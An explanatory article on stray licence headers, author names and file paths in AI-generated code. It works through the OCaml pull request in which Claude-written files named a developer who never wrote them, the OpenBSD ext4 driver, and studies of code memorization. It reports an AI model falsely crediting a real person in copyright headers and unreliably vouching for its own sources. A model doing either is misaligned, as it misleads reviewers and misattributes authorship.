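# Stray licence headers, author names and file paths in AI-written code, and what they show about the model

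## What provenance traces are, and an example from the OCaml compiler

AI models that write software sometimes include text that points to somebody else's project, such as the name of a programmer who never worked on the file, another company's copyright notice, or a path on a stranger's computer. Any such text in generated code is a *provenance trace*. One kind is the *stray notice*, a licence or copyright notice that nobody requested and that is not the project's own. People disagree about what these traces mean. Some read them as signs that the model copied the accompanying code. Others read them as a learned habit, since many source files begin with a notice and a model trained on them tends to begin its own files the same way. The disagreement matters because copied code can carry legal duties, and the person who receives generated code often has little else to judge by.

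A case from November 2025 shows how hard the judgement can be. It concerns OCaml, a programming language with an open-source compiler.

### The pull request

Joel Reymont, who describes himself as "not a compiler developer by trade", wanted to debug OCaml programs on a Mac. A debugger can stop a program at a given line and print its variables only if the compiler has recorded how the machine code corresponds to the source. Many compilers record this in a format called DWARF, and OCaml's *Chapter 21 Native debugging (gdb, lldb)* describes its use in the native-code compiler. Reymont found the Mac support inadequate and had AI write what was missing. The result was a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) of more than 13,000 lines, according to 21CTO's summary, *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*.

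Reymont described who did what in the OCaml forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which gives a language model tools for reading files and running commands. ChatGPT 5, running in OpenAI's agent Codex, reviewed the code, and Claude addressed the issues from each review. Codex also wrote roughly the last tenth, where Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont steered both over several days and typed no code himself.

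Some of the new files named Mark Shinwell of Jane Street Europe as an author. Shinwell is a real developer who contributes to OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's fork of the OCaml compiler (a separate version built from the same code). OxCaml already has the DWARF support that Reymont wanted. Reviewers asked where the code had come from and why it carried Shinwell's name. Reymont replied to the first question that what mattered was how he had obtained the code, and he described how the work was split between the two agents. His reply about the name soon spread beyond the project, and a note of 27 November by joshua stein (2025) quotes it: "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

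The name was one of several signs pointing to OxCaml. A developer in the forum thread wrote that the submission "seems to be largely a copy of the work done in OxCaml" and cited three similarities. Both versions lacked debugging information for OCaml's object system, and both changed the constructors of "shapes", a data structure in which the compiler records how definitions fit together. They also both printed values through Python scripts rather than a language plug-in inside the debugger. The tone was friendly, and the developer mentioned having a similar branch. 21CTO attributes the remark about copying to Tim McGilchrist, an OCaml contributor.

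Shared gaps are often better evidence of copying than shared features, because two people who solve the same problem independently will agree on the solution more often than on what to leave out. These gaps are only suggestive. Object support is an obvious feature to postpone in a first version, and Reymont explained the Python plug-in by saying he hadn't bothered with a C++ one. The change to the shapes constructors is the most specific of the three, and comparing the two sets of changes line by line would be far more informative than noting their broad resemblance.

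Reymont then asked an AI for what he called a code attribution analysis, and reported in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* that "it claims that there are substantial differences". 21CTO's summary instead says that Shinwell asked the AI, which answered that no code came from OxCaml. Reymont's version is preferable because it is first-hand, but it makes a weaker claim, since a thoroughly reworked copy would also show substantial differences. The finding also doesn't explain how Shinwell's name got into the files. A later section discusses whether to trust a model's account of its own sources.

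Gabriel Scherer, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request. According to 21CTO, he objected that an automated tool that assigns copyright to real people creates legal ambiguity. He also objected that nobody had discussed the design beforehand, that the project had too few people to review a change of that size, that the code would need upkeep for years, and that parallel work was under way in OxCaml, though it was not yet ready to merge into the original compiler. The stray name probably did not decide the matter, because no maintainer was willing to take on the 13,000 lines, even with correct headers.

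In a more conciliatory comment that Reymont quoted on the forum, a maintainer described two incompatible ways of developing software, neither of them fundamentally wrong, and attributed part of the trouble to the project's lack of a clear policy on AI-assisted contributions. The OCaml community has argued about such a policy since. In the forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a software maintainer complained about contributors who do not disclose their use of AI. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* tries to address this problem by using metadata and attributes in the source code to deliberately mark what AI has written. From such a label, the reviewers would have learned that Claude wrote the DWARF files, but nothing about OxCaml.

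### Licence headers and the duties behind them

A licence header is the comment at the top of a source file that names the copyright holder and the terms of use. It can be very short if the terms are given elsewhere. According to the OCaml compiler's README, as reproduced in the Fedora Linux package *fedora 35 4.12.0*, every file marked "Copyright INRIA" belongs to INRIA, a French research institute, and is covered by the conditions in a separate file called LICENSE. Those two words are enough to identify the file's owner and terms, at least on paper, so a wrong name there could misstate both.

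Many projects shorten the header further with an SPDX identifier, a standard code for a licence. The line "SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT" lets a scanning program recognise the MIT licence without parsing legal text. The identifier doesn't name the copyright owner, and many unrelated projects use the same line, so a stray one in AI-written code is weak evidence of where the code came from.

The licence named in a header usually imposes an attribution duty, the obligation to keep the author's notice with the code. The MIT licence allows almost any use as long as all copies or substantial portions of the software include the copyright notice and the licence text. The Apache 2.0 licence requires anyone who redistributes modified source to keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require derived works to be released under the same terms.

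In the OCaml case, a reader cannot tell from the header naming Shinwell whether the files derived from his work in OxCaml. If they did, the header was roughly what the licence would call for, and deleting it to tidy up would have been a mistake. Otherwise, it falsely credited him with code he had never seen.

### How a model comes to write a header

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces. In the first and largest stage of training the model receives documents and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a file with the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower the loss

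L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum runs over the whole file. Unless the developers strip the headers out beforehand, the copyright line counts towards the loss just as the code does, and nothing in the formula separates a legal notice from a function.

Some parts of a header are much harder to predict than others. The standard wording of a popular licence recurs in so many files that a model soon gives each next token a probability near 1. At a probability of 0.99, the loss for a token is about 0.01 (in natural logarithms). The copyright holder's name is much harder to predict. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, several hundred times as much. Training therefore rewards the model for using any cue to the likely author. The header comes before the code, so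 these cues have to come from elsewhere, such as the file path or repository name, which some training sets place before each file.

Later training on conversations and graded tasks adjusts these probabilities. When the finished model writes a new file, it still predicts one token at a time, based on everything in its context, which includes the user's request, the tool's instructions and the files the agent has opened so far. The model may therefore write a particular header because it was common in the training data, because the agent has just read a file with a similar one, or for both reasons.

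*Verbatim memorization* is a model's ability to output a long passage of its training data word for word. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the start of a training document and checking whether its continuation matches the original exactly for a fixed length, often 50 tokens. Short matches, such as a single for-loop, aren't good evidence of memorization because they can occur by accident or convention.

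This definition doesn't fit headers well. The licence wording, which makes up most of a header, easily passes a 50-token test, but it appears in so many files that a match doesn't point to any one of them. The name and perhaps a year identify the project, but they are only a handful of tokens. A model may well have memorized the MIT licence in the strict sense, but that alone is no reason to think it has memorized the program below it.

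### Kinds of trace

Some provenance traces narrow down a source more than others. The table's examples are the opening of the MIT licence, a name from the OCaml case, and a made-up file path.

| Kind of trace | Example | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Licence text | "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, …" | A licence, and with it thousands of projects |
| Names and dates | "Mark Shinwell, Jane Street Europe" | A person or company, and with a year a rough period |
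| File paths | /home/alice/render/src/mesh.c | One computer, or one project's directory layout |
| Repository identifiers | A project's name, an issue number, the hash of a commit | One repository, sometimes one change within it |

The order is only rough. A path like src/main.c is useless as evidence, and an unusual surname can be stronger evidence than the name of a widely cited project. Traces are also more useful together. An issue number alone doesn't identify an issue, but anyone can look it up if the repository's name appears next to it.

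### Where a trace can come from

When an agent writes code, a stray notice could come from the training data or from three other places. Discussions of these notices tend to assume the training data, which was reasonable for early code-completion tools because they saw little besides the open file.

A trace from the *training data* gets into the model's output through its weights, the numbers set during training. It may be part of a long passage the model memorized, or it may come only from an association between a subject and a name.

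A trace can also come from *files that the agent read during the task*. Agents routinely search the web, read documentation, run commands and open neighbouring files to match a project's style. A listing of a project's history, for example, contains every contributor's name. Once such text is in the model's context, the model can copy it without remembering anything from training.

The *tool or sandbox around the model* also leaves traces. By default, Claude Code adds a line to commit messages that credits Claude as co-author. The sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code keeps users' files in a directory called /mnt/data, and that path ends up in scripts that people run elsewhere. A reader who doesn't know the tool could mistake the path for a remnant of someone else's project.

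The last possibility is *invention*. A model that has learned to put a name after the word "Copyright" can generate a plausible year and a plausible name that refers to nobody in particular. A common name will sometimes match a real programmer's by chance.

A single trace can combine these origins. For example, an agent may copy a header's layout from a neighbouring file and fill in a name from its training data.

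### The four origins in the OCaml case

The sandbox is the easiest explanation to rule out. There is no reason why Claude Code or Codex would supply the name of a Jane Street developer, and a user name taken from the settings of Reymont's machine would presumably have been Reymont's. It is nearly as easy to rule out that a model invented the name. Shinwell exists, the employer is correct, and he contributes to the fork that has the feature in question. A made-up name would be unlikely to match all three facts, and a later section shows how to quantify such a match with a likelihood ratio. A model may still have invented the header's claim that Shinwell wrote these files.

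The remaining possible sources of the name are the training data and the files that the agents read, where they could have seen it in two different places.

One possible source of Shinwell's name is the OCaml compiler itself. The agents were changing that code base, and Reymont describes telling his AI to follow its practices, which is close to telling it to make new files look like old ones. OCaml's *All Releases*, the collected release notes, lists Shinwell as the source of bug reports and of a suggestion behind a change to how the runtime switches between threads. Reporting a bug does not put someone's name in a file header, but a developer with this record probably appears in some upstream headers. If an agent used one of those files as its pattern, it could have copied the name with the rest of the comment block, and the code below need not be based on OxCaml at all.

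The other place is OxCaml, whose source is public on GitHub. Reymont knew about it before he submitted anything. In an earlier forum thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, he announced that he would add DWARF support next. A developer pointed him to the work in OxCaml and in the debuggers LLDB and GDB, and suggested that he help with that instead of starting a new effort. Reymont had also tried OxCaml. He later recalled that native debugging on the Mac had delighted him until trouble with packages spoiled it. A copy of OxCaml may therefore have been on the machine where the agents worked, and even without one, an agent with web access could have fetched the files.

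All this shows that the agents could have read an OxCaml file, but not that either did. When Reymont describes how he starts such a project, he says his instructions cover what the debugger should be able to do, the style of the code base and the tests. He does not mention OxCaml.

The change in DWARF version is a further, though slight, hint that the agents drew on OxCaml. The commits that Reymont showed on the forum, dated 13 November, implemented DWARF 4. The developer who pointed him to OxCaml described the work there as DWARF 5, and the later pull request also implemented DWARF 5. The agents could have turned to OxCaml in between, but the change can be explained without it, because Reymont had already said in *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!* that he would upgrade to version 5 if the first attempt worked.

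The same thread contains the earliest suggestion that training data had influenced the code. Someone asked why the code used DWARF 4 when a newer version existed, and another participant proposed, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", that the model had picked it up from a 2016 pull request to add DWARF 4 support to OCaml, which the maintainers had rejected. Reymont instead cited a crash in the macOS linker and the narrower adoption of version 5. Still, DWARF code for OCaml had been public for nine years, long enough to have reached the training data of both models. Whether it did is unknown, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a list of the files it trains on.

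Training could explain the name in the headers in two ways. A model might have reproduced a stretch of Shinwell's code along with its header, which would support the suspicion of copying. Or it might have learned only that files about debugging in the OCaml compiler tend to have Shinwell's name at the top, and added the name to new code, which would be only an attribution error. A name and an employer are too little text to show which happened, so the code below them has to be tested. It would also help to know which model wrote the headers, because two models from two companies wrote parts of the submission.

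The header could still have come from upstream OCaml, from OxCaml files that an agent read during the work, or from training. The agents' session logs could help identify the source, because Claude Code and Codex both save transcripts on the user's machine that list the files opened and the commands run. If a transcript showed an agent opening an OxCaml file shortly before it wrote the header, it would be almost certain that the header came from OxCaml files read during the work. If the transcript showed no such step and no upstream file contained Shinwell's name, training would be the likely source. A comparison with OxCaml's code would still be needed to show whether a model had retained the program or only the name.

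## The view that a stray notice is a sign of copying

When reviewers saw Mark Shinwell's name in Reymont's files, they asked where the code had come from, as many programmers would have. Two people who have never met can write the same sorting function because they are solving the same problem, but solving a problem would not lead anyone to write "Copyright 2014" followed by a stranger's name. Those words are arbitrary, so they must come from a file that contained them. If the model got them from its training data, it has retained at least part of that file, and it would be odd for it to retain the header but not the program.

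The way models learn and write gives this reasoning some support. Models are trained on both a header and the code below it, and a distinctive header makes the rest of its original file more likely to follow. A stray notice could therefore mark the point where a model starts to reproduce a file, and could help it continue.

People who hold this view often say that a model stores its training files. Research on books supports a milder claim. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 200 books. The amount memorized varied enormously, and in extreme cases a model could generate a whole book almost word for word. They argue that a model that reproduces its training text like this must also hold the text in some encoded form. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative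 AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) add that, unlike a database, the model's weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data. For a memorized work, these are strong enough that the model could generate it again. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

No model can have kept all of its training data. StarCoder, an open model for writing code, has 15.5 billion parameters, which take up 31 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) puts StarCoder's training data at 3 terabytes, roughly a hundred times as much, and ordinary compression doesn't come close to that ratio. But the argument for copying requires only that the model kept the file the notice came from, so it depends on which kinds of text a model retains.

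### Licence text in memorized code

Yang and colleagues provide detailed evidence that code models memorize notices, but their main experiment is now dated. It used CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved only 3.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt. They chose CodeParrot partly because its training data, about five million Python files, was public and small enough for them to search directly for an output.

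The researchers gave CodeParrot only the marker that stands for the beginning of a text and let it write up to 512 tokens, 20,000 times. They then ran a clone detector, a program that finds duplicated code, on the outputs. It found 40,125 different passages of at least six lines that matched the training data exactly, including comments and spacing. About 57% of the outputs contained memorized text.

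Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 381 passages by content. Licence and copyright text appeared in 216 of them. Import statements, the lines near the top of a Python file that load other libraries, appeared in 129. Method definitions appeared in 39, usage instructions in 31, and docstrings, which describe what a piece of code does, in 30.

The paper's best-known figure from this sample is that 277 of the 381 passages contained documentation, a category that includes licences. It also gives a total of 239 for code logic, which includes imports. Both totals may count some passages twice, because each is the exact sum of its subcategories and a passage could belong to more than one. A licence followed by usage instructions, for example, would add two to the 277. The figure of 216 for licences doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to quote.

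The researchers also tried three other ways of starting the model, and sorted 381 memorized passages for each.

| How the model started | Licence and copyright | Import statements | All code logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker only | 216 | 129 | 239 |
| Start marker, with extra randomness in the first tokens | 288 | 80 | 100 |
| The definition line of a function | 222 | 112 | 304 |
| The text repeated most in the first run, which was licence text | 150 | 211 | 330 |

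Extra randomness made licences more common and code logic rarer. Yang and colleagues suggest that code logic is harder to memorize, so the model fails to reproduce it once its first few tokens are unusual. The model could evidently still reproduce licence text despite the added randomness.

The third row most closely matches how people used early completion tools, which finished a function after the programmer typed its first line. Licence text was about as common there as in the first row. According to the researchers, CodeParrot first completed the function and then wrote a licence and imports, much as if it were starting another file. In such output, the notice comes after the function and may be unrelated to it.

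### Size, length and repetition

Larger models memorized more. CodeParrot-small, which has 110 million parameters and the same training data, produced 23,574 different memorized passages in 20,000 outputs, compared with 40,125 for the full model. Longer outputs also contained more memorized passages. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, CodeParrot's total rose from 26,420 to 61,787, about 2.3 times as many passages from up to four times as much text. New passages became rarer as the model produced more outputs, but ten million outputs still contained over eight million different ones.

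The most important factor for stray notices is repetition in the training data. The more often a passage occurred there, the more often CodeParrot tended to write it. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both counts ranked the passages in the same order. CodeParrot's developers had already removed exact duplicate files, but that does little to reduce repeated licences, because files with different code can carry the same licence.

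None of this shows how often today's assistants add stray notices to ordinary work. Leading models are far larger than CodeParrot, which would tend to increase memorization. They have also been trained further on instructions and tasks, and they usually write in response to a detailed request, with a project's files in their context. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the rate from 2025 or 2026, so headers like the ones in the OCaml pull request could be rare accidents or fairly common.

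### From the notice to the code below it

A model may have memorized a notice without memorizing the program that came with it. The last row of the table offers some support for the view that the two go together. When CodeParrot started from licence text, the count for code logic rose from 239 to 330, so the model did continue from licences into memorized code. However, the sample contained only passages that the researchers had already matched to the training data, so the table doesn't show how often an output that opens with a licence continues with a memorized program. A reviewer looking at the code under a stray notice needs that rate.

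Another of Yang and colleagues' results is evidence against this view. They ranked outputs by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities, on average, to the tokens in a text. Among outputs of up to 256 tokens from CodeParrot-small, the 100 with the lowest perplexity all contained memorized text, and all of that text was licence information. The researchers then ranked the outputs by comparing the large model's perplexity with the small model's, which favours passages that only the large model has memorized well. Even then, only 12% of the memorized passages contained code logic. A model that has memorized so little code logic compared with other text could easily put a memorized notice above code that it had not memorized.

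Bigger models did reproduce more of the programs themselves. The researchers used the same comparison of perplexities to pick the 100 most suspicious outputs from StarCoder and 100 from InCoder, a model that Meta used internally. They searched GitHub by hand and found exact matches in 75 of the StarCoder outputs and 81 of the InCoder outputs. About 65% of the StarCoder matches and 90% of the InCoder matches involved code logic. These results show that code models memorize more than boilerplate, but they don't show how often either model copied, because the researchers had selected the likeliest cases.

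More recent tests suggest that models reproduce popular example code especially easily. Phillip Torrone, managing director of the electronics company Adafruit, ran 332 probes of open-weight models using Adafruit's published code. The news summary *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates* reports that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reproduced 53% of one example script for a small display. Models reportedly memorized code at 10 to 100 times the rate for text, with textbooks at around 0.15%. Whether a model refused to reproduce a file depended on how the tester worded the request.

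The 53% overlap comes from one short file that many hobbyists have copied. Part of it may be licence text, since Adafruit's older example scripts often open with the full MIT licence. But a script contains much more than its header, so the licence alone is unlikely to explain an overlap this large.

Torrone complains that good code gets "absorbed and reproduced without your name attached", which is almost the reverse of what happened in the OCaml case. If models often reproduce code without its notice, a reviewer who investigates only the files with stray notices will miss much of the copying.

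### Names and personal details

A personal detail can be much better evidence of copying than a licence because fewer files contain it. Yang and colleagues scanned the same 20,000 CodeParrot outputs for such details, separately from their taxonomy. After removing local network addresses and placeholder emails, they found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys (secret strings that give access to an account or service) that also appeared in the training data. Programmers often put their email address in a file's header, so some of the 914 were probably part of copyright notices.

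In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) looked for personal data in the output of Codex, the OpenAI model then used in GitHub Copilot. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they could not search it as Yang and colleagues had done. Instead, they wrote prompts designed to draw out personal information and filtered the answers with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. They then searched GitHub for the remaining answers and checked the results by hand. About 8% of the prompts (43) led to a leak. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use, since few people write prompts for this purpose.

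The researchers did not count answers they couldn't find on GitHub. Codex might have invented them, or their source might have disappeared from GitHub after training, and the researchers couldn't tell which without the training data. A reviewer who searches for the name in a stray notice and finds nothing has the same problem.

Niu and colleagues also observed what they call indirect leaks. When prompted about one person, Codex tended to produce details about someone else closely connected to that person in the training data. This only partly supports the copying view. The details were real, and Codex had evidently retained them from public code, but it produced them when prompted about somebody else, which does not look like the faithful replay of a file. Something similar may have happened with Shinwell's name.

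One StarCoder output is much easier to trace to its source. It listed four cryptocurrency addresses and a contact email, and Yang and colleagues found the same text on GitHub with a different email. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses in the training data to protect privacy, and the researchers think the model had learned the altered version. The cryptocurrency addresses were unchanged. They are long, seemingly random strings that no model could plausibly produce just by learning how files usually begin. If a stray notice contained anything as distinctive, there would be good reason to suspect copying, at least of the notice itself. The source could still be any of several files, because people who ask for donations often paste the same addresses into every project they publish.

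### How maintainers act on the suspicion

Maintainers usually have to decide whether to accept a contribution without access to the training data or expertise in recognizing memorized text. Corbet (2026), in *Leading items*, a page of the Linux news site LWN, describes one such decision by OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are strict about licences. On 17 March 2026, Thomas de Grivel sent them a driver for ext4, a filesystem widely used on Linux. It could read and write ext4 disks and passed a standard checking program. The files contained several copyright claims but did not explain how de Grivel had produced the code.

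De Grivel had described the driver on a personal blog as "pure AI", made with ChatGPT and Claude Code, and wrote that "No Linux source files were ever read to build this driver." De Grivel kept adding to the post, *OpenBSD ext4fs update* (2025), until late March 2026.

OpenBSD's developers were still worried, because Linux's ext4 driver is under the GPL and they do not want GPL code in their system. The models had almost certainly trained on the Linux driver, and several people worried that the new driver might legally be a derived work of it. Christian Schulte thought the problem went beyond AI, because most of the documentation for ext4 leads back to GPL code, so even someone writing a driver by hand would have to rely on it. Damien Miller wrote that the submission "clearly draws heavily from an existing work" and that the project could not take the legal risk.

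The critics suspected copying because a well-known GPL program did the same job and the models had probably trained on it. They did not need a stray notice, and Corbet reports no Linux developer's name or GPL header in the driver. Rejecting code on these grounds is cautious, but it has a rationale. If the project turns down a good driver, it loses one feature, whereas removing a copied one years later could mean rewriting everything that depends on it.

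Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, rejected the driver on different grounds. He pointed out that copyright law allows people to reimplement structures and algorithms, so an independent driver for ext4 is not a problem in itself. But OpenBSD needs permission to redistribute the code, and only a copyright holder can give it. De Raadt argued that the law does not yet recognise the AI, the company behind it or the person who directed it as the copyright holder. He put the chance of accepting such code at zero. His objection would apply even if none of the code had been copied.

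*OpenBSD ext4fs update* also suggests a source that the critics had not considered, because it says most of the code came from OpenBSD's existing driver for ext2, an older Linux filesystem. According to the post, the AI tools asked to look at Linux source files perhaps five times, and de Grivel refused each time. If that is right, much of the new driver did derive from existing code, but from code that OpenBSD already distributes. The obvious duty would then have been to keep the ext2 driver authors' notices, and a search for traces of Linux would not have revealed that duty.

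On 23 March de Grivel announced that all the AI-generated code would go, leaving only the parts written by hand.

### Text that thousands of files share

The copying view is weakest when a notice uses standard wording, because text found in thousands of files cannot be traced to any one of them. When a model writes the MIT licence above a new function, there may be no single source, since the model probably learned the wording from all of those files together.

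Yang and colleagues' test does not address this problem, because it counted a passage as memorized if it appeared in both the output and the training data, however many files contained it. Counterfactual memorization is a stricter standard that requires the model to depend on one particular example to produce the text. A common licence would nearly always fail it, because without any one file the model could still learn the same words from thousands of others.

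Program code can be just as widely shared. To illustrate the legal risk, Yang and colleagues show a function named "read" that CodeParrot reproduced word for word from a repository under the Apache licence. Apache Thrift, a tool for connecting programs written in different languages, automatically generates functions with this pattern for the Python projects that use it, so very similar functions exist in many repositories. The match shows that CodeParrot had memorized the pattern, but the model could have learned it from any of those repositories.

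This difficulty is general because the passages that a model repeats most readily tend to be the ones that appear in the most files, as GitHub also noted in its 2021 study of recitation by Copilot. Those passages are the least useful for finding a source. Even with a name like Shinwell's, which narrows the search considerably, a reviewer doesn't know which of the developer's files to compare with the new code.

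## The view that a stray notice is a learned habit

On the opposing view, a stray notice mainly shows that the model has learned how source files begin. In many projects, every file is supposed to start with a notice, and programmers often add it before they write any code. A model starting a new file does the same, and fills in a year and a name that fit the setting. The notice is then a formality, and a reader can't tell from it whether the model copied the code below.

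More than half of the memorized passages that Yang and colleagues sampled from CodeParrot contained licence text, which fits this account. The account also explains how a name can suit the subject of a file that the person didn't write, as Shinwell's did in the OCaml case.

### GitHub's study of Copilot

In 2021 GitHub published *Research recitation*, a study by Ziegler, one of its engineers, of how often its code-completion tool, Copilot, quoted training data. Programmers still cite the study, although Copilot has changed a great deal since. Ziegler examined the Python suggestions Copilot made to nearly 300 employees who used it in their daily work during an internal trial. The data covered 453,780 suggestions from 396 user weeks. A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

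A program then searched for overlaps with the training data. It split each suggestion into "words", counting brackets and punctuation marks as words and ignoring spaces, and kept the suggestion if at least 60 consecutive words matched. An average line of code has about ten such words, so the threshold was roughly six lines. Text the user had already typed counted towards the 60, so even a short completion could qualify if it finished a common passage.

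The filter kept 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand, and Ziegler sorted them by hand. Many were near-repeats, because Copilot often made much the same suggestion again after the user typed another line. Removing these left 185. Ziegler set aside another 144 that didn't seem like quotation. Some repeated a short pattern, some were standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and some were the obvious way to use a popular library. Ziegler called the remaining 41 recitations. That is one for every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks), or one in about 11,000 suggestions.

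The recited passages were mostly very common. All 41 appeared in at least ten different training files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Ziegler found that Copilot recited mostly in generic settings like this one, where it had little context, usually at the beginning of a file.

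GitHub was studying its own product, which is a reason for caution. In *Research recitation*, a brief note on the study, Bjarnason (2021) called it "hugely biased" but didn't say where the bias lay. He also accused GitHub of explaining away the fact that Copilot is a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a model that strings together pieces of its training text. GitHub published the matched passages so that others could sort them differently. Even if all 185 distinct cases counted as recitations, the rate would be only about one every two user weeks.

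The 60-word threshold is a bigger problem for studying stray notices. A line such as "Copyright 2014" followed by a name is far too short to pass the filter on its own, so the study couldn't count the traces that best identify a source. Also, not all 41 recitations were boilerplate. One came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which people had uploaded in several variations.

The rate is also hard to apply to a modern agent. Copilot in 2021 mostly completed code that a person had begun, and GitHub later made it wait until a file had some content, which would have prevented some of the recitations. An agent creates whole files, so it often writes the opening lines, where Copilot was most likely to recite. But it usually has a detailed request and other project files in its context, and Ziegler's results suggest that such specific material makes recitation less likely.

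### Fixed wording and open slots

The habit view also has a simple mathematical basis. A model writes a passage one token at a time, so the probability that it writes the whole passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. If a licence has 200 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, the probability that it would write the licence word for word is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82.

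The model recalls the fixed text of the notice but guesses at the slots. The name is much less certain than the fixed text because the model spreads its probability over many candidates. If the author of one particular training file gets 0.001, the probability of that file's full notice, with that name, is about 0.82 × 0.001, or 0.0008. The model would write it roughly once in 1,200 attempts, and would far more often put somebody else's name with the same licence.

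The same calculation shows why a model can reproduce a notice perfectly but not the program that came with it. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Passage of 200 tokens | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Licence text | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| Code that the model has not memorized | 0.9 | 0.0000000007 |
| Code that the model has memorized | 0.999 | 0.82 |

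A model that gives each token a probability of 0.9 predicts the code well, but the chance that it would write all 200 tokens exactly as in the original is less than one in a billion. However, as the last row shows, memorized code is as easy to reproduce as a licence.

Everything in the model's context can narrow its choice of name. In a file about debugging information in the OCaml compiler, a handful of names may share most of the probability. Once the model has written "Mark" in such a file, "Shinwell" becomes very likely, and then so does "Jane Street Europe". A correct name with the correct employer may therefore come from a single learned association.

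Names are especially common in licence headers. For *StarCoder* (2023), Li, Ben Allal and colleagues paid crowd workers to mark personal details in 12,000 source files of about 50 lines each. Not counting placeholders, the workers marked 3,105 names in licence headers and 2,477 elsewhere. The researchers had picked many of the files because they seemed to contain email addresses, keys or similar details, so the proportion in ordinary code may differ. Still, when a model is trained on such files, a large share of the names in its training data are in licence headers.

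Next, the researchers wanted to remove personal names before training StarCoder, but their detection program was bad at distinguishing names in headers from other names, so they had it replace every name it detected with the same placeholder. StarCoder could still learn the wording of the licences, but not most of the authors' names. Even if it memorized a whole program, it would seldom have had the right name to put above it.

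Research on other models supports the distinction between common text and rare details. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. It counts a passage as memorized if a model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly, and it divides memorized passages into three groups. *Recitation* covers text with many duplicates in the training data, and software licences are one of the paper's standard examples. *Reconstruction* covers text that follows a predictable pattern, such as a numbered sequence, which a model can complete correctly even if it never saw that passage. *Recollection* covers all other memorized passages.

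Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size, which fits the habit view. But recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorized passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. The recollected prose included many legal texts, even though legal wording is so repetitive. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized small differences between versions of the same text. If so, a large model might sometimes recall the name in a particular notice that a small model could only guess.

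In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) reduced memorization by changing how models learn. They first trained six open code models further on files from 25 recent Python projects, and the models memorized frequent and predictable snippets most. The researchers then repeated the training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise. This favours patterns that many examples share over the details of any one of them. Memorization fell substantially for every type of snippet, including licences, while the models remained about as good at writing code. In one example, the method reduced memorization of an email address but the model still retained the format, so a model can evidently learn what belongs in such a slot without retaining what a particular person put there.

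### File paths and repository names in training data

A model can learn to write file paths and repository names out of habit in the same way, because developers often add them to the training files on purpose. Li and colleagues placed the repository's name, the file's name and a rough count of its GitHub stars (a measure of popularity) before the code, each after a special marker. They included each item independently with a 20% chance, so about half of the files had none. They did this so that the model would also work without this information.

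The successor model relied more heavily on context. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the training data included the repository name and file paths half of the time and kept all files from the same repository together, in random order. When a model trained this way predicts the top of one file, the tops of other files from the same project are often in its context. If those files all have the same notice, the model lowers its loss by copying it. An agent that copies a neighbouring file's header into a new file is doing what this training rewards.

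Some training also requires the model to produce paths itself. *Seed-Coder* (2025) collected 74 million commits, or recorded changes, from 140,000 repositories. For each commit, the model received the message, the project's README, its directory structure and a few relevant files, and had to predict which files had changed and how. This gives a model a lot of practice at working out file paths, so a generated path such as src/mesh.c may be a guess about how such projects arrange their files. A path containing a stranger's home directory is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't help predict the layout of anyone else's project.

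A path may also affect the code that follows it. On the programming test HumanEval, StarCoder sometimes left a problem effectively blank, with a comment such as "Insert code here". To prevent this, the researchers put the path solutions/solution_1.py before each problem, along with a comment announcing the correct implementation of the exercise. The first version of *StarCoder* reports that the score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%. This is probably because public code contains many exercises with gaps for students to fill, and a file in a folder called "solutions" is likely to have the answers.

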